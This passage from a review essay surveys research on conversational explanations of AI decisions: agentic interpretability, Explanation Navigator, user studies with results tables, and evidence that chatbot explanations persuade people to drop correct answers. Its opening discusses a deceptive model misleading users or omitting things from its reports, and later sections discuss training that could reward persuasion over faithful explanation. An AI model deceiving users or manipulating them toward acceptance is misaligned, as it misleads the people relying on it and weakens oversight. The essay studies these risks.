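A deceptive model could use the conversation to mislead its user. Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool in that case, and recommend inspective methods when the stakes are high. They argued in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so researchers should use the time to catch up. They also suggest questioning a model while altering its internals, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see. This could work only if the researchers understand the internals well enough to recognize a contradiction, which depends on progress with inspective methods.

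One objection is that the researchers are devaluing those methods, to which they reply that a conversation can draw on them. Another is that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine and agree on. The researchers propose that the model write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which people can then correct. The report would make the conversation easier to share, but a model that left something out of the conversation could leave it out of the report too.

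An honest model may also be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who form correct sentences but often cannot state the rules. They hope that a user's questions and hypothetical cases will help the user and the model work out the answer together. That would require checking the model's claims against its behaviour, for instance by asking the user to predict how it will respond to new inputs. The paper reports no such experiment, and its examples are hypothetical.

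### A chatbot that corrects misreadings

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested a narrower dialogue that corrects conclusions an explanation does not support. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how the applicant's result would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same.

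People generally read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted to know something an explanation did not cover, they rarely concluded that it did not contain the answer. All nine took a steep curve to mean that an input had mattered most to the current result. Four thought they could tell from a negative SHAP score which way to change the input. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help, because people stuck to a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told them what was wrong with their first conclusion.

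Explanation Navigator adds that missing step by identifying what the user wants to know and checking it against a prepared list of what each type of explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation on the screen cannot answer the question, the chatbot explains why and presents one that can. A language model handles the conversation, while ordinary software calculates the scores and curves.

Suppose the bank's applicant sees her feature scores and asks whether she would get the loan without the missed payment. The chatbot would explain that the scores divide her current result among the features and do not predict the effect of changing one. It would then rerun the network without the missed payment and tell her that the bank would still refuse her.

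### Understanding rose, but ratings barely moved

Xuan and colleagues tested the system with 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or curves. A third had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. Another third also had a chatbot that pointed out unsupported conclusions but offered no further explanation, and the rest had the full system. Those with a chatbot asked it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using a chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to only four of these, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

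| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP scores, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Two of the paper's totals for SHAP scores do not match its separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions. Those results imply totals of about 44 percent with the explanation only and 72 percent with the full system. The gain is about 27 points with either set of totals.

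Measured understanding therefore rose substantially, but people did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. They rated the full system more useful than the chatbot that only stated limits. Among people shown SHAP scores, those with the limits-only chatbot rated the explanation as less detailed than those with no chatbot did, presumably because they now knew what was missing.

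Users of the full system also did about 13 points better on the answerable questions, which suggests they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, since that would have lowered their scores on those questions. A more serious concern is that the researchers had prepared the chatbot for mistakes they heard in the interviews, then tested people on much the same types of question. It might do worse with mistakes nobody had foreseen. The test also came straight after the conversation and measured whether people understood the explanation, not whether they made better decisions.

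### Whether the conversation itself helps

The comparison group received only a short note, so a longer written guide to the same misreadings might have helped just as much as a chatbot. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared a chatbot with written help in a study of 42 people who predicted bicycle rentals. Everyone saw the same charts of a deliberately flawed model. Half could also question a chatbot, while the other half could read fixed questions and answers. In a later test without either form of help, the chatbot group answered 50 percent of questions about the model correctly and identified its errors 34 percent of the time, compared with 47 and 31 percent for the readers.

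Neither difference was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the result much, but their statistics are compatible with a benefit of up to about 15 points in understanding. Many participants also made little use of the help on offer.

The quality of the conversation seems to matter. In *SimXAI* (2026), people answered more questions correctly after the researchers replaced the dialogue component of a system called TalkToModel, and 80 percent preferred the new version. But the study compared two chatbots over 30 sessions, so it cannot show that either is better than a good page of text.

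None of these systems comes close to what Kim and colleagues describe. Explanation Navigator responds when a question reveals a misunderstanding, but it does not model what an individual reader knows and plan its teaching around that.

### When an explainer learns what its reader will accept

A system that can detect what confuses a reader may also be able to predict what would convince them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the closest evidence. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One chatbot offered a menu of questions, another also referred to the three reasons the person had given for their first decision, and a third used GPT-4 and let people ask anything.

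| Help given with the AI's advice | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 57% |
| Dashboard of explanations | 57% | 29% |
| Chatbot with a menu | 58% | 23% |
| Chatbot that used the person's reasons | 57% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 57% | 11% |

Every form of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer, and the GPT-4 chatbot did so significantly more than the dashboard. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot spent the longest on the task, but the reasons they gave for their decisions matched the model's SHAP ranking least well. He and colleagues conclude that both the dashboard and the chatbots worked as "persuasive technology". Their planned tests found no significant improvement in understanding from conversation over the dashboard, although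 they claim one in their abstract.

The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person had few chances to resist it. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan. The result concerns fluency more than adaptation. The chatbot that used people's own reasons did no more harm than the one with a menu, but did not protect them either. The researchers did not train any chatbot on readers' reactions, so the experiment does not show a system learning to persuade.

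Such training could easily reward persuasion, though. If a company trained Explanation Navigator to earn high ratings, ratings for ease of understanding would barely reward it for correcting misreadings, and ratings for detail could train it to stop mentioning an explanation's limits. Researchers sometimes set similar goals. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) counts greater acceptance of explanations and trust in them as improvements alongside better understanding, but greater acceptance and trust are improvements only if the explanations deserve them.

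Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose systems that adapt to each reader and answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?". They based the design on interviews with six nurses and six AI experts and have not tested it on readers. A nurse may well find such an answer more useful when the recommendation is sound, but when the recommendation is wrong, the system may make a convincing case for it. Meske and colleagues recognize that someone has to ensure the explanations are faithful, but leave open who is responsible if they are not.

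Researchers could measure the danger by training one tutor to earn good ratings and another to improve readers' scores on a later test. Readers would have to take the test without the tutor, as the grandmasters did, and it would have to include cases where the AI is wrong. If the first tutor's readers felt better informed than the second's but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, the first tutor would have learned to persuade them.
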